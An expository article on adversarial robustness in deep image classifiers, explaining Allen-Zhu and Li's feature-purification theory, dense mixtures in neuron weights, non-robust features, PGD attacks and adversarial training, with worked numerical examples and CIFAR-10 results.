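# Feature purity and simplicity bias as sources of robustness in deep networks

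## What purity, simplicity and robustness mean in a neural network

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving the right answer when someone makes a small, deliberately chosen change to its input. Deep neural networks mostly lack it after ordinary training. An image classifier can label 95% of unseen photographs correctly, then get all of them wrong after changes that a person would barely notice. Two of the many proposed causes concern the inside of the network. One is that its internal detectors may be impure, so that each responds to traces of patterns other than its own. The other is that robustness may depend on how simple a solution training produces, though researchers disagree about whether simplicity hurts or helps.

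### Neurons and features

A neural network passes its input through a sequence of layers, each made of neurons. A neuron has a weight vector $w$, with one weight for each of its inputs $x$. It multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the products (written $\langle w, x\rangle$), subtracts a threshold $b$, and applies a non-linear function. This is usually the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result, $\mathrm{ReLU}(\langle w, x\rangle - b)$, is the neuron's activation. A layer's activations form the input vector to the next layer, and the last layer produces one score per class. Training lowers a loss, which measures how wrong the scores are, by moving the weights in small steps opposite to the loss's gradient.

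A feature is a pattern that the network detects. *Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) identifies a feature with the weight vector of a neuron. Other researchers identify it with a direction in a layer's activations, and this direction can span many neurons. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) writes the activations as $h(x) \approx \sum_j a_j(x)\, v_j$, where $v_j$ is the direction for concept $j$ and $a_j(x)$ measures how strongly the concept is present. If a layer represents more features than it has dimensions (superposition), some of the directions must overlap.

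### Attacks of limited size

An adversarial example is an input $x + \delta$ that the network misclassifies although its true class is the same as that of $x$. The size of $\delta$ must be kept within a limit $\varepsilon$, since an unlimited change could replace a cat with a dog. Size is commonly measured by the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, or the $\ell_2$ norm, which is ordinary length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, with a limit of 8 brightness levels out of 255 in $\ell_\infty$ or of 0.5 in $\ell_2$ (on pixel values from 0 to 1). Spread evenly over the image, an $\ell_2$ change of 0.5 is about two brightness levels per value. In an example from Microsoft Research, a classifier recognises a panda with 82% confidence but, after a faint perturbation,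 labels it a papillon dog with over 99% confidence.

The standard way to find such perturbations is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the basis of both attack and defence. It uses the same gradients as training but changes the image and leaves the weights fixed. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm, each step is

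$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right),$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ the network's weights, $y$ the true label and $\alpha$ the step size. The attacker starts at a random point within the allowed distance of the original image, moves every pixel value by $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss, and then applies $\Pi$, which pulls any value that has strayed too far back to the limit. After some number of repetitions the attacker checks whether the network's answer has changed. A cheaper attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes one large step.

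Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the worst perturbation within the limit. Nobody can search all perturbations of a large network's input, so a reported robust accuracy is the accuracy against a particular attack, and a better attack can only lower it. One CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained scored 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against PGD with seven steps and 45.8% with twenty. They trusted PGD because 100,000 random restarts on the same image ended at very similar loss values, with no outliers. Another gradient-based attack is therefore unlikely to do much better, though this doesn't rule out rare, isolated failures.

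Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training objective:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The inner maximum is the loss under the worst perturbation in the allowed set $S$, and the outer minimum is over weights, to keep that loss low. In practice, the training program runs PGD against the current network on each batch of images, updates the weights on the perturbed images with their true labels, and repeats. This lowers accuracy on clean images. The wide network that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 reached 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training, but 87.3% after adversarial training, with the 45.8% under attack.

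### Purity

Researchers use "pure", or similar words, for at least three properties. Allen-Zhu and Li treat each input as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary, and call a neuron pure if its weight vector points along a single pattern. In interpretability research the closest term is "monosemantic", which *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) defines as activating if and only if a certain feature is present. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) cites a well-known example of the opposite, a polysemantic neuron, which fires for two types of animal faces and also for car bodies.

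The remaining property is class selectivity, which concerns the labels. *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020) computes it from a neuron's average activation on each class. If $\mu_{\max}$ is the highest of these averages and $\mu_{-\max}$ is the mean over the other classes, the index is

$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}},$$

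which runs from 0 (the same response to every class) to 1 (a response to one class only).

A made-up classifier shows how far these properties can diverge. Suppose it sorts pictures into cars, lorries and cats. Each picture contains at most five patterns from a dictionary of 401. The patterns are perpendicular to one another, and each one present in a picture has strength 1. Every car and lorry has wheels, while whiskers and a particular sofa cushion appear only in the cat pictures. A neuron fires when its weighted input exceeds 0.5.

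| Neuron's weight vector | Cosine with its closest pattern | Fires for one concept only? | Class selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 1.00 | Yes | 0.33 |
| Wheel, plus 0.02 of each of the 400 other patterns | 0.93 | Yes | about 0.33 |
| Whiskers plus cushion | 0.71 | No | 1.00 |

The whiskers-and-cushion neuron is perfectly class-selective and impure in both of the other senses. The plain wheel neuron is as pure as a neuron can be, yet its selectivity is low because two classes have wheels. (*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) acknowledges a related limit of the index: a unit with some information about many classes scores low.)

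The middle row matters most for robustness. On natural pictures the 400 traces add at most 0.1 to the neuron's input, so it fires exactly when a wheel is present, and someone who tested it only on such pictures would call it monosemantic. But a perturbation of length 1, spread evenly over the 400 patterns, adds 0.4. That is not quite enough to fire this neuron without a wheel, but the same perturbation also raises the input of every other neuron that carries the same traces. Allen-Zhu and Li call a set of traces like this a dense mixture. A strictly pure feature has no dense mixture and responds only to one underlying pattern, even on inputs that do not occur naturally.

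### Simplicity

"Simple" also has two meanings. A simple feature is a pattern that is easy to compute from the input, such as the overall colour of a picture rather than the shape of an animal. A simple function is a simple rule that maps the whole input to the answer, such as one that separates two classes with a flat plane.

A complex function can consist entirely of simple features. Allen-Zhu and Li compare two classifiers on their synthetic data, both of which measure how much of each dictionary pattern the input contains. One is linear and takes a weighted sum of all the measurements. The other sets every small measurement to zero before summing. Both use the same simple features, but the second function is more complex and far more robust, because it discards the many small changes that the linear classifier adds up. With $d$ patterns in the dictionary and about $k$ of them in any one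 input, perturbations of $\ell_2$ length around $1/\sqrt{d}$ are enough to make the linear classifier fail, whereas the thresholded one remains accurate under perturbations of nearly $1/\sqrt{k}$. For $d = 10{,}000$ and $k = 25$, these lengths are 0.01 and 0.2, ignoring constants.

Mądry and colleagues illustrate the same idea with a drawing in which a straight line separates two sets of points but cuts through the small squares around them that represent the allowed perturbations. In their experiments, adversarial training with PGD made small networks predict the same class for every image, although ordinary training of the same networks worked.

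### Robust and non-robust features

Much of the earlier literature treated adversarial examples as aberrations, due to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces or to too little training data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many of them come from patterns that really do predict the label. Their definition of a feature is broader than either of those above: any function $f$ from inputs to numbers, scaled to mean zero and variance one. With labels $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, $\mathbb{E}[y\, f(x)] \geq \rho$ for some $\rho > 0$. It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation:

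$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y\, f(x+\delta)\right] \geq \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0.$$

A non-robust feature is useful on normal data, but a small perturbation can reverse its correlation with the label. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, robust or not.

In their best-known experiment, they trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. For every training image they picked a wrong target class, used PGD to perturb the image (by at most 0.5 in $\ell_2$) until the network assigned it to that class, and then relabelled the image with the target. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with dogs labelled as cats, for example. They trained a fresh network on it and tested that network on the unaltered, correctly labelled test images. The new network scored 63.3% when they had chosen the target classes at random, and 43.7% when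 they had shifted every class to the next one in a fixed order. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%.

The lower number, 43.7% from the fixed-shift images, is the better evidence. With random targets, a perturbation can add faint traces of ordinary, robust patterns from the target class. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) showed that this happens. A linear model restricted to ten provably robust features learned enough from the random-target images to score 23.5% on the real test set. Trained the same way on the fixed-shift images, it scored 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. In those images the visible shapes are consistently paired with the wrong class, so a network that relied on them would do badly on the test set, and something else must account for the 43.7%.

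In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built training images that retained mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network, then trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. It had 21.9% robust accuracy at the same limit, compared with 0.0% for ordinary training on the original images and 70.9% for adversarial training. Filtering the data therefore gave some robustness without changing the training method, though less than a third of what adversarial training achieves.

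Non-robust features can't explain every adversarial example. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed perturbations that fool one network but not ten others trained separately on the same task. In $\ell_2$, they fooled a newly trained network 1.7% of the time, compared with 82.5% for ordinary PGD perturbations. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with these perturbations, the new network scored 2.8% on the true labels. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls those that don't "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one particular set of weights.

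The relationship between non-robust and impure features is less settled. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small but predictive pieces of patterns that people recognise, such as a dog's nose, and are entangled with the robust features for those patterns. That would make the two ideas similar. Still, a non-robust feature in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues is a property of the data that any network could find, while a dense mixture is a property of a network's weights. In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, the perturbations that exploit this mixture run in directions that the original data do not contain.

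### Competing explanations

One hypothesis is that purity causes robustness. Allen-Zhu and Li prove a version of it for two-layer ReLU networks on synthetic data and support it with experiments on deeper image classifiers. If the hypothesis holds generally, any method that removes dense mixtures should make a network more robust, with or without adversarial training.

Another claim is that simplicity causes robustness. The linear classifier above counts against this as a general rule, but Nakkiran gives an example that supports it. He trained a network to tell nearly all-black images from nearly all-white ones, with 10% of the labels wrong. After one pass through the data, the network had found the obvious boundary and was robust. By the time it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including wrong ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel flipped its answer on almost every test image, although a linear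 classifier for the same task can withstand changes of 0.9. The effect of simplicity seems to depend on what the added complexity does, which was to memorise wrong labels in this example and to suppress faint signals in Allen-Zhu and Li's.

The last possibility is that regularisation produces both purity and robustness. Regularisation here means anything in training that constrains the solution in general, such as a penalty on large weights. Purity and robustness would then be correlated across networks even if changing purity alone had no effect on robustness.

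## How ordinary training mixes a trace of every feature into each neuron

Allen-Zhu and Li (FOCS 2021) argue that impurity is a by-product of ordinary gradient descent. Their proof covers a two-layer ReLU network trained on synthetic data. The network starts from random weights and trains on clean, correctly labelled inputs until it classifies nearly all new ones correctly. During training, each useful neuron picks up a main feature along with a dense mixture of faint traces of all the other features.

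### The data

The inputs follow the sparse coding model, which Microsoft Research describes as widely used for images and text. In symbols, with noise added to the dictionary patterns, an input is

$$x = Mz + \xi.$$

The columns $M_1, \dots, M_d$ of the matrix $M$ are the patterns, which have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The vector $z$ lists how strongly each pattern is present. Only about $k$ of its $d$ entries are nonzero, where $k$ is smaller than $\sqrt{d}$. Each nonzero entry has size at least $1/\sqrt{k}$ and is equally likely to be positive or negative, and the patterns occur independently of one another. The noise $\xi$ can be about as long as the signal, but it spreads over all $d$ directions, so it changes the strength of any one pattern by only about $1/\sqrt{d}$.

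The label is

$$y = \mathrm{sign}\,\langle w^*, z\rangle,$$

where $w^*$ is a fixed vector whose entries all have roughly the same size. Every pattern therefore counts as evidence for one class or the other, and none is decisive.

For example, let $d = 10{,}000$ and $k = d^{0.36} \approx 27.5$, and set every constant in the theory to 1, including the entries of $w^*$. An input then contains about 27.5 patterns on average, each with strength $+0.19$ or $-0.19$, and the label is the sign of their sum. Each pattern appears in about one input in 363, and when it does, its sign matches the label about 58% of the time.

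### The network and its training

The network adds up the outputs of $m$ neurons, with $m$ somewhat larger than the number of patterns:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \Big[\mathrm{ReLU}(\langle w_i, x\rangle - b_i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-\langle w_i, x\rangle - b_i)\Big].$$

Each neuron here is a mirrored pair of ReLUs. Its output is positive if $\langle w_i, x\rangle$ exceeds the threshold $b_i$, negative if $\langle w_i, x\rangle$ is below $-b_i$, and zero in between. The sign of $f(x)$ is the predicted class.

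Gradient descent adjusts only the weight vectors $w_i$. The output weights stay fixed at $+1$ and $-1$, and Allen-Zhu and Li raise the thresholds by hand during training. The loss is the logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-y f(x)})$, plus a weight-decay term.

### How a neuron gets its main feature

Random initial weights align every neuron slightly with some patterns. With 10,000 patterns, the strongest of these alignments is about four times the typical one, but the neuron's cosine with that pattern is still only about 0.04.

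The threshold turns this small lead into a large one. It starts high enough that a neuron fires on few inputs, and the favoured pattern affects which ones more than any other pattern does. Since the pattern's sign agrees with the label slightly more often than not, updates on those inputs tend to increase the neuron's weight on the pattern. The neuron then fires more reliably when the pattern is present, so later updates increase the weight further. Meanwhile, the threshold rises and blocks weaker signals.

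Allen-Zhu and Li borrow the term "lottery ticket" from research on pruning networks. A neuron is a winning ticket for a pattern if its initial weight on that pattern is large, has the right sign, and clearly exceeds its weights on all the others. The network has more neurons than patterns so that every pattern has at least a few winning tickets. Neurons without a clearly dominant pattern keep small weights and contribute little to the output.

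If the story ended there, the winners would be pure.

### How the traces build up

When a neuron fires on an example $(x, y)$, gradient descent adds a small positive multiple of $y\,x$ to its weight vector. But $x$ contains all the patterns in that input, including about 26 unrelated to the neuron's main feature. Each of these also agrees with the label 58% of the time, so when it is present, it gets the same update on average as the main feature.

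The patterns differ only in how often they are present when the neuron fires. The main pattern $M_j$ is there nearly every time. Another pattern $M_{j'}$ is there only by coincidence, in a fraction $k/d$ of those inputs, so its weight grows about $k/d$ times as fast. In the numerical example, the average push per firing is about 0.029 along the main pattern and about 0.00008 along each of the others.

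After training, a winning neuron thus has the form

$$w_i \;\approx\; w^*_j M_j \;+\; \frac{k}{d} \sum_{j' \neq j} w^*_{j'} M_{j'},$$

up to constants and an overall scale. The first term is the pure feature and the second is the dense mixture. Each trace is only 0.00275 times as strong as the main feature, but there are 9,999 of them.

The traces also have coordinated signs. Adding them all up gives (apart from the missing $j$-th term) a multiple of the vector $Mw^* = \sum_j w^*_j M_j$, and this direction has a special property. The push that an example gives along it is proportional to

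$$\langle y\,x,\; Mw^*\rangle \;\approx\; y\,\langle w^*, z\rangle \;=\; |\langle w^*, z\rangle|,$$

which is never negative, because $y$ is by definition the sign of $\langle w^*, z\rangle$. Leaving noise aside, every example on which the neuron fires pushes its weights the same way along $Mw^*$, whatever the class. In a dense direction perpendicular to $Mw^*$, pushes from different examples cancel on average.

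This also explains why some remedies fail. More data doesn't help, because the drift towards $Mw^*$ is an average over the whole distribution, not a result of sampling error. Weight decay shrinks the entire weight vector by the same factor at each step, so the ratio of traces to main feature stays the same. The updates get smaller as the network improves, but this doesn't help either, because they shrink along the main feature and the mixture at the same time.

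The clean loss does little to favor a pure network over a mixed one, so the path that gradient descent takes decides which one training produces. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (Xing, Lin and colleagues, 2024) sets aside the training algorithm and examines which two-layer networks come close to the lowest possible clean loss, using a data model very similar to Allen-Zhu and Li's. Many do, including networks whose neurons mix several features, and these mixed networks can have a much higher loss under attack than the best achievable. The neurons in this study mix a limited number of features at comparable strength, which is a coarser impurity than the faint traces Allen-Zhu and Li describe.

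### What Allen-Zhu and Li prove

By Theorem 5.1, clean training with enough examples and a suitably wide network reaches nearly 100% accuracy on new inputs, and the winning neurons have the form above.

By Theorem 5.2, the same network has almost no robust accuracy. If $k$ is larger than roughly $d^{1/3}$, a perturbation along $Mw^*$ of $\ell_2$ length about $\sqrt{d}/k^2$ makes the network misclassify nearly every input. This remains true with unlimited training data, with weight decay, and after very long training.

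A perturbation of length $\tau$ along $Mw^*$ changes each pattern's strength by about $\tau/\sqrt{d}$. A neuron's mixture adds up $d$ such changes, each with weight $k/d$, which shifts the neuron's input by $\tau k/\sqrt{d}$. About $k$ neurons are active on any input, so the score shifts by $\tau k^2/\sqrt{d}$. A typical clean score is about 1, so the attacker needs $\tau \approx \sqrt{d}/k^2$ to reverse it.

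An attacker can always ignore the mixture and weaken the patterns present in the input, which takes a perturbation of length about $1/\sqrt{k}$ and works on pure networks too. The mixture therefore makes a network more vulnerable only if the perturbation needed to exploit it, of length about $\sqrt{d}/k^2$, is shorter than $1/\sqrt{k}$, which gives the condition $k > d^{1/3}$. If inputs are sparser than that, the traces are too faint to allow a smaller perturbation.

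### A worked example

This example compares two networks, again with $d = 10{,}000$ and $k \approx 27.5$, and with one neuron per pattern. In the pure network, neuron $i$ has weights $M_i$. In the mixed network, it has weights $M_i + 0.00275 \sum_{j \neq i} M_j$. The example omits noise and sets the threshold at 0.1, about halfway between the values for an absent pattern (0) and a present one (0.19). To simplify the arithmetic, we assume that a neuron over its threshold passes on its whole input. A ReLU would subtract the threshold first, which would lower the clean score without changing the shifts calculated below, so the simplification favours the defender.

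The mixture in each neuron has length $0.00275 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} \approx 0.28$, compared with 1 for the pure part, so its squared length is about 7.6% of the pure part's. The mixed neuron's cosine with its main pattern is still 0.96, so someone who inspected the weights would see one clear pattern, slightly blurred.

On a clean input whose active patterns sum to 1, the pure network scores 1 and the mixed network scores about 1.07. The traces add slightly to the score, in the correct direction.

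Now the attacker subtracts 0.0015 from the strength of every pattern, a perturbation of total length 0.15. For comparison, natural noise of length 1 changes each pattern's strength by about 0.01. In the pure network, each active neuron loses 0.0015, and the 27.5 active neurons together lose 0.04. In the mixed network, each active neuron loses a further $0.00275 \times 10{,}000 \times 0.0015 \approx 0.041$ through its mixture, which lowers the score by about 1.1 over all the active neurons. Together with the pure part's 0.04, this takes the score from 1.07 to about $-0.1$ and flips the predicted class, without any neuron crossing its threshold.

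| | Pure network | Mixed network |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of a neuron with its main pattern | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Clean score | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| Shift from a dense perturbation of length 0.15 | 0.04 | 1.18 |
| Typical shift from random noise of length 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Shift from weakening only the active patterns, length 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.84 |

Random noise of the same length does almost nothing to either network, because its effects on different patterns have random signs and mostly cancel. Ordinary testing therefore doesn't reveal the mixture, even when the test images are noisy.

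The last row of the table supports the theory less well. An attacker who weakens the 27 or 28 patterns present shifts the pure network's score by 0.79, two-thirds of the shift that the dense perturbation causes in the mixed network. At this size, purity makes the network harder to fool but far from safe. The dense perturbation flips the mixed network's decision on roughly 70% of inputs. The rest, which have unusually large scores, survive it.

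The theorems concern large $d$, and the gap between the two attacks widens as $d$ grows. With $d$ = 1,000,000 and $k = d^{0.4} \approx 251$, the dense attack needs a length of about 0.016, while the direct attack on active patterns needs 0.063. The mixture's squared length is then about 6% of the pure part's, slightly less than before. In a real network, the gap depends on how many patterns the network contains and how sparse they are, and nobody has measured either precisely.

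### Why one perturbation fools many networks

Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that a perturbation computed on one network also fools another trained separately. The theory attributes this to the mixture $Mw^*$, which depends only on the dictionary and the labelling rule. Two networks with different random starts will assign the patterns to different neurons, but all of their winning neurons contain this same mixture. The same dense perturbation therefore lowers both scores, even if the attacker does not know which neuron in the second network detects which pattern.

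The perturbation depends on the input only through its class. The attacker subtracts a multiple of $Mw^*$ from inputs labelled $+1$ and adds it to inputs labelled $-1$.

The dense mixture is closer to the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues than the difference in definitions suggests. The weighted sum $\langle Mw^*, x\rangle$ predicts the label well on natural data, but a tiny perturbation reverses its prediction. In the example above, a perturbation of length 0.15 shifts the sum by 15, when its normal size is about 1. The sum is therefore a useful, non-robust feature by their broad definition. Gradient descent adds a faint copy of it to neurons that mainly detect something else. The perturbation still looks nothing like the data, because a natural input contains 27 or 28 patterns and $Mw^*$ contains all 10,000. The cosine between the input and $Mw^*$ is about 0.01.

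Perturbations that fool a single network and no others, like the ones that Nakkiran constructed, need some other explanation.

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, proved that a single perturbation can also fool different networks on different inputs in another setting. Their data form $k$ clusters in $d$-dimensional space, with nearly perpendicular centres of length $\sqrt{d}$. These data can be classified by a robust two-layer network, whose answer changes only under a perturbation of length on the order of $\sqrt{d}$. Yet gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, converges to a network that a much smaller perturbation can fool. As in Allen-Zhu and Li's model, this perturbation depends on the data distribution but not on the test example or the particular network.

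### Which assumptions carry the result

Raising the thresholds by hand seems to be the most artificial part of the set-up. The higher thresholds silence neurons with no clearly dominant feature and stop winning neurons from responding to weak signals, so much of the sparsity used later in the proof depends on them. Allen-Zhu and Li say they made this simplification to keep the analysis manageable. That is a fair reason, but gradient descent might not move the thresholds in the same way on its own.

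Some later work suggests that gradient descent mixes features even without the schedule. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, let gradient descent train the thresholds along with the weights, on clustered data like those of Frei and colleagues. Each neuron still combined features, and much more heavily than in Allen-Zhu and Li's analysis. Its weight vector came close to an even average of the cluster centres, with no dominant feature. A perturbation of length about $\sqrt{d/k}$ then makes the network misclassify, although a network with one neuron per cluster could withstand lengths of order $\sqrt{d}$. With 100 clusters, that is a tenfold difference. The result supports the claim that gradient descent mixes features unnecessarily, but it doesn't confirm the specific form that Allen-Zhu and Li derive, with one strong feature and thousands of faint traces.

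The fixed output weights seem less of a worry. Li and colleagues fix them too, but Frei and colleagues train both layers and still find that gradient flow converges to a non-robust network. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) also train both layers and get the same result in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, but they prove it only for perturbations of the training examples, and for training sets with fewer examples than the input has dimensions. Both proofs characterise the network that training converges to without tracking individual neurons, so they don't show whether a dense mixture causes the non-robustness.

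These proofs all cover two-layer networks. In a deeper network, later layers take in activations shaped by training, so the argument has no fixed dictionary $M$ to start from. Microsoft Research lists extending the proofs to deeper networks, perhaps with purification at each level of a hierarchy, as future work.

Sparsity is the assumption that matters most. It makes the traces faint, because other patterns are rarely present when a neuron fires. It also makes them harmless on natural inputs, where the mixture changes the score by a fraction of about $k^2/d$, or 7.6% in the example. The assumption that patterns occur independently also matters. In real photographs, wheels and windscreens turn up together, so a wheel neuron would presumably pick up a stronger trace of windscreens than of whiskers. The researchers acknowledge something like this in the account from Microsoft Research, where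 they say that natural images have much richer structure than sparsity and that the mixtures clean training creates may have structure beyond being dense. They also report that perturbations against an ordinarily trained image classifier look like random noise, as the theory predicts. This is only weak evidence for the theory, since several other explanations of adversarial examples also predict noise-like perturbations.

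Under a different assumption about the data, a network can lack robustness even without mixed features. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, divide each synthetic image into patches. A few patches contain a strong pattern for the image's class, such as a cat's ears, and many more contain a weak one that resembles noise, such as fur texture. The network adds up its responses over all patches, so the weak pattern contributes more to the total because it appears in so many of them. Clean training therefore teaches the network mainly the weak pattern, which a small perturbation can replace with the weak pattern of another class. A network that relies on this weak pattern is not robust, even if its neurons detect nothing else and are therefore perfectly pure.

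## How adversarial training removes the mixtures

Allen-Zhu and Li argue that clean training already finds most of each robust feature, and that adversarial training keeps these features but removes the dense mixture from each one. They call this feature purification. On this account, the network becomes robust mostly without learning new patterns that resist small perturbations or giving up the fragile patterns it already uses.

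To test the claim, they compare a neuron's weight vector at initialisation, $w^{(0)}$, after clean training, $w$, and after further adversarial training, $w'$. Their measure of similarity is the absolute cosine:

$$\theta(z, z') = \frac{|\langle z, z'\rangle|}{\|z\|_2\,\|z'\|_2}.$$

If purification is right, then for most neurons:

- $\theta(w^{(0)}, w)$ and $\theta(w^{(0)}, w')$ are small, for example below 0.2, because both kinds of training move the weights far from their random start.
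- $\theta(w, w')$ is large, for example above 0.8, because adversarial training changes only a small part of what clean training found.
- The cosine between two different neurons is small, again below about 0.2. Otherwise a high $\theta(w, w')$ would mean little, since any neuron would resemble any other.

### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 5.3 uses the same synthetic data and two-layer network as the results on clean training. It starts from the clean-trained network and continues gradient descent on perturbed inputs. The attack that matters most is the fast gradient method (FGM), which takes one step of the full permitted length $\tau$ against the gradient of the score:

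$$\delta = -\tau\, y\, \frac{\nabla_x f(x)}{\|\nabla_x f(x)\|_2}.$$

For $\tau$ slightly below $1/\sqrt{k}$, the trained network has nearly 100% robust accuracy on new inputs against every perturbation of length $\tau$, even though training used only FGM. If training uses another attack, the theorem guarantees robustness only to that attack. No classifier could withstand much larger perturbations on these data, because a perturbation of length about $1/\sqrt{k}$ can weaken each pattern present just enough to reverse the sign of their weighted sum, which determines the label.

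Adversarial training hardly changes the weights. Summed over all neurons, the squared change in the weights is a vanishing fraction of their squared length as $d$ grows. Adversarial training also takes only about $k^2/\eta$ steps at learning rate $\eta$, compared with about $d/\eta$ for clean training. For $d = 10{,}000$ and $k = 27.5$, that is roughly $760/\eta$ steps compared with $10{,}000/\eta$, ignoring constants.

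Allen-Zhu and Li point out that the theorem can't specify the final weights exactly, because it also covers poor attacks, which a network can resist while keeping some of its mixtures. For FGM, they infer from the network's robustness that the mixtures have been removed, in the sense that whatever remains of them can no longer change the output much.

A companion theorem gives a similar result for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. Another shows that changing the features is necessary for robustness. In the neural tangent kernel, a simplified version of the network, the features stay at their random starting values and training only changes how the network combines them. On the same kind of data, no such model gets meaningfully above 50% robust accuracy, even against much smaller $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, however it is trained.

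### How perturbed examples reverse the drift

The worked example from the clean-training analysis, in which each neuron in the mixed network has weight 1 on its main pattern and 0.00275 on each of the 9,999 others, shows why this happens. When a neuron fires on a perturbed input, gradient descent adds a small multiple of $y(x + \delta)$ to its weights. The $y\,x$ part is the same as in clean training, and on average it adds 0.029 along the main pattern and 0.00008 along each other pattern.

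Adversarial training adds the $y\,\delta$ term. The gradient of the score is the sum of the active neurons' weight vectors. With 27.5 active neurons, its component is about 1.08 on each pattern present in the input and about 0.076 on each absent one. Reversing the gradient and scaling it to length 0.15 changes these to $-0.017$ and $-0.0012$. The main pattern therefore still gains about 0.012 per firing, but each trace now loses about 0.001, more than ten times what it gained per firing in clean training. As the traces shrink, the attack perturbs absent patterns less, so the correction shrinks too.

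Training on clean images can't remove the mixtures, since they barely affect the clean loss. Allen-Zhu and Li add that even a network that starts with perfectly pure weights would develop mixtures if clean training continued. They also expect adversarial training from random weights, the usual practice, to keep the mixtures from forming.

### Accuracy on CIFAR-10

Their 2020 experiments use CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and two versions of ResNet, a deeper design. The table gives robust accuracy for ResNet-34, with clean accuracy in brackets. The $\ell_\infty$ attacks are seven-step PGD. The $\ell_2$ attacks take four steps and also add random noise to the image.

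| Attack | Clean training | Adversarial training from random weights | Adversarial training from clean-trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 0.0% (93.9%) | 61.4% (82.3%) | 61.9% (83.9%) |
| $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 0.0% (93.9%) | 45.7% (71.6%) | 46.0% (73.7%) |
| $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 0.0% (93.9%) | 59.8% (78.3%) | 60.0% (79.2%) |
| $\ell_2$, 1.0 | 0.0% (93.9%) | 42.3% (64.3%) | 42.2% (65.5%) |

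The initial weights make almost no difference to robust accuracy after adversarial training. This justifies the theory's choice to start from clean-trained weights, but it is weak evidence for purification, because a network that replaced all of its features could reach the same accuracy.

The clean accuracies are harder to reconcile with the theory, because they fall by 10 points in the mildest case and by 28 in the harshest. They should stay about the same if adversarial training removes only faint traces that don't affect performance on natural images. Adversarial training of real networks therefore seems to remove something useful as well, or to prevent the network from learning it.

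Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has since improved a lot. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences by their accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, and also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence. *Initial Query* includes a copy of the table from about 2024 as a data-extraction exercise. The best network in that copy has 71.07% robust and 93.27% clean accuracy, and was trained with 50 million additional synthetic images. The current record is at least that high. This clean accuracy is nearly what Allen-Zhu and Li got from clean training, so robustness did not require most of the 20-point loss in their 8/255 experiment. The leaderboard doesn't measure purity, so we can't use it to determine whether the better networks have purer features.

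### Purification in one layer at a time

The theory describes a single layer of features, so Allen-Zhu and Li designed an experiment to isolate one layer of a deep network. They first adversarially trained a ResNet-34, which has 31 convolutional layers, for 50 epochs (passes through the data). Then they picked a layer $\ell$, froze every layer below it, and reset layer $\ell$ and everything above it to random weights. They trained the reset layers on clean images for 50 epochs, and then adversarially for up to 50 more. They did this for nine choices of $\ell$, from 9 to 29.

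The frozen layers make the comparison fair because layer $\ell$ receives its inputs through the same weights throughout, so any change in its neurons' responses comes from its own weights. After the clean phase, the networks had over 80% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. After the adversarial phase, they had over 65% clean accuracy and over 42% robust accuracy against the $\ell_2$ attack of size 1.0. Allen-Zhu and Li report that the cosines follow the predicted pattern.

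The 0% result is perhaps the most informative. With $\ell = 29$, the first 28 convolutional layers come from a robust network, yet clean training of the last few layers still removes all of the robustness. The theory predicts this if gradient descent mixes features wherever it can change them. A simpler explanation is also possible, in which the robust layers still pass on some fragile but predictive signals and the new layers learn to rely on them.

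### What the cosine leaves open

A cosine of 0.8 between two weight vectors is far above chance, since random vectors with 500 entries typically have a cosine of about 0.04. Most of the direction learned in clean training therefore survives, but 36% of the squared length of $w'$ lies outside the direction of $w$. In the worked example, removing the whole mixture gives a cosine of 0.96, with about 7% of the squared length outside that direction. The suggested threshold therefore allows a change about five times as large, in squared length, as the one needed to remove the mixture.

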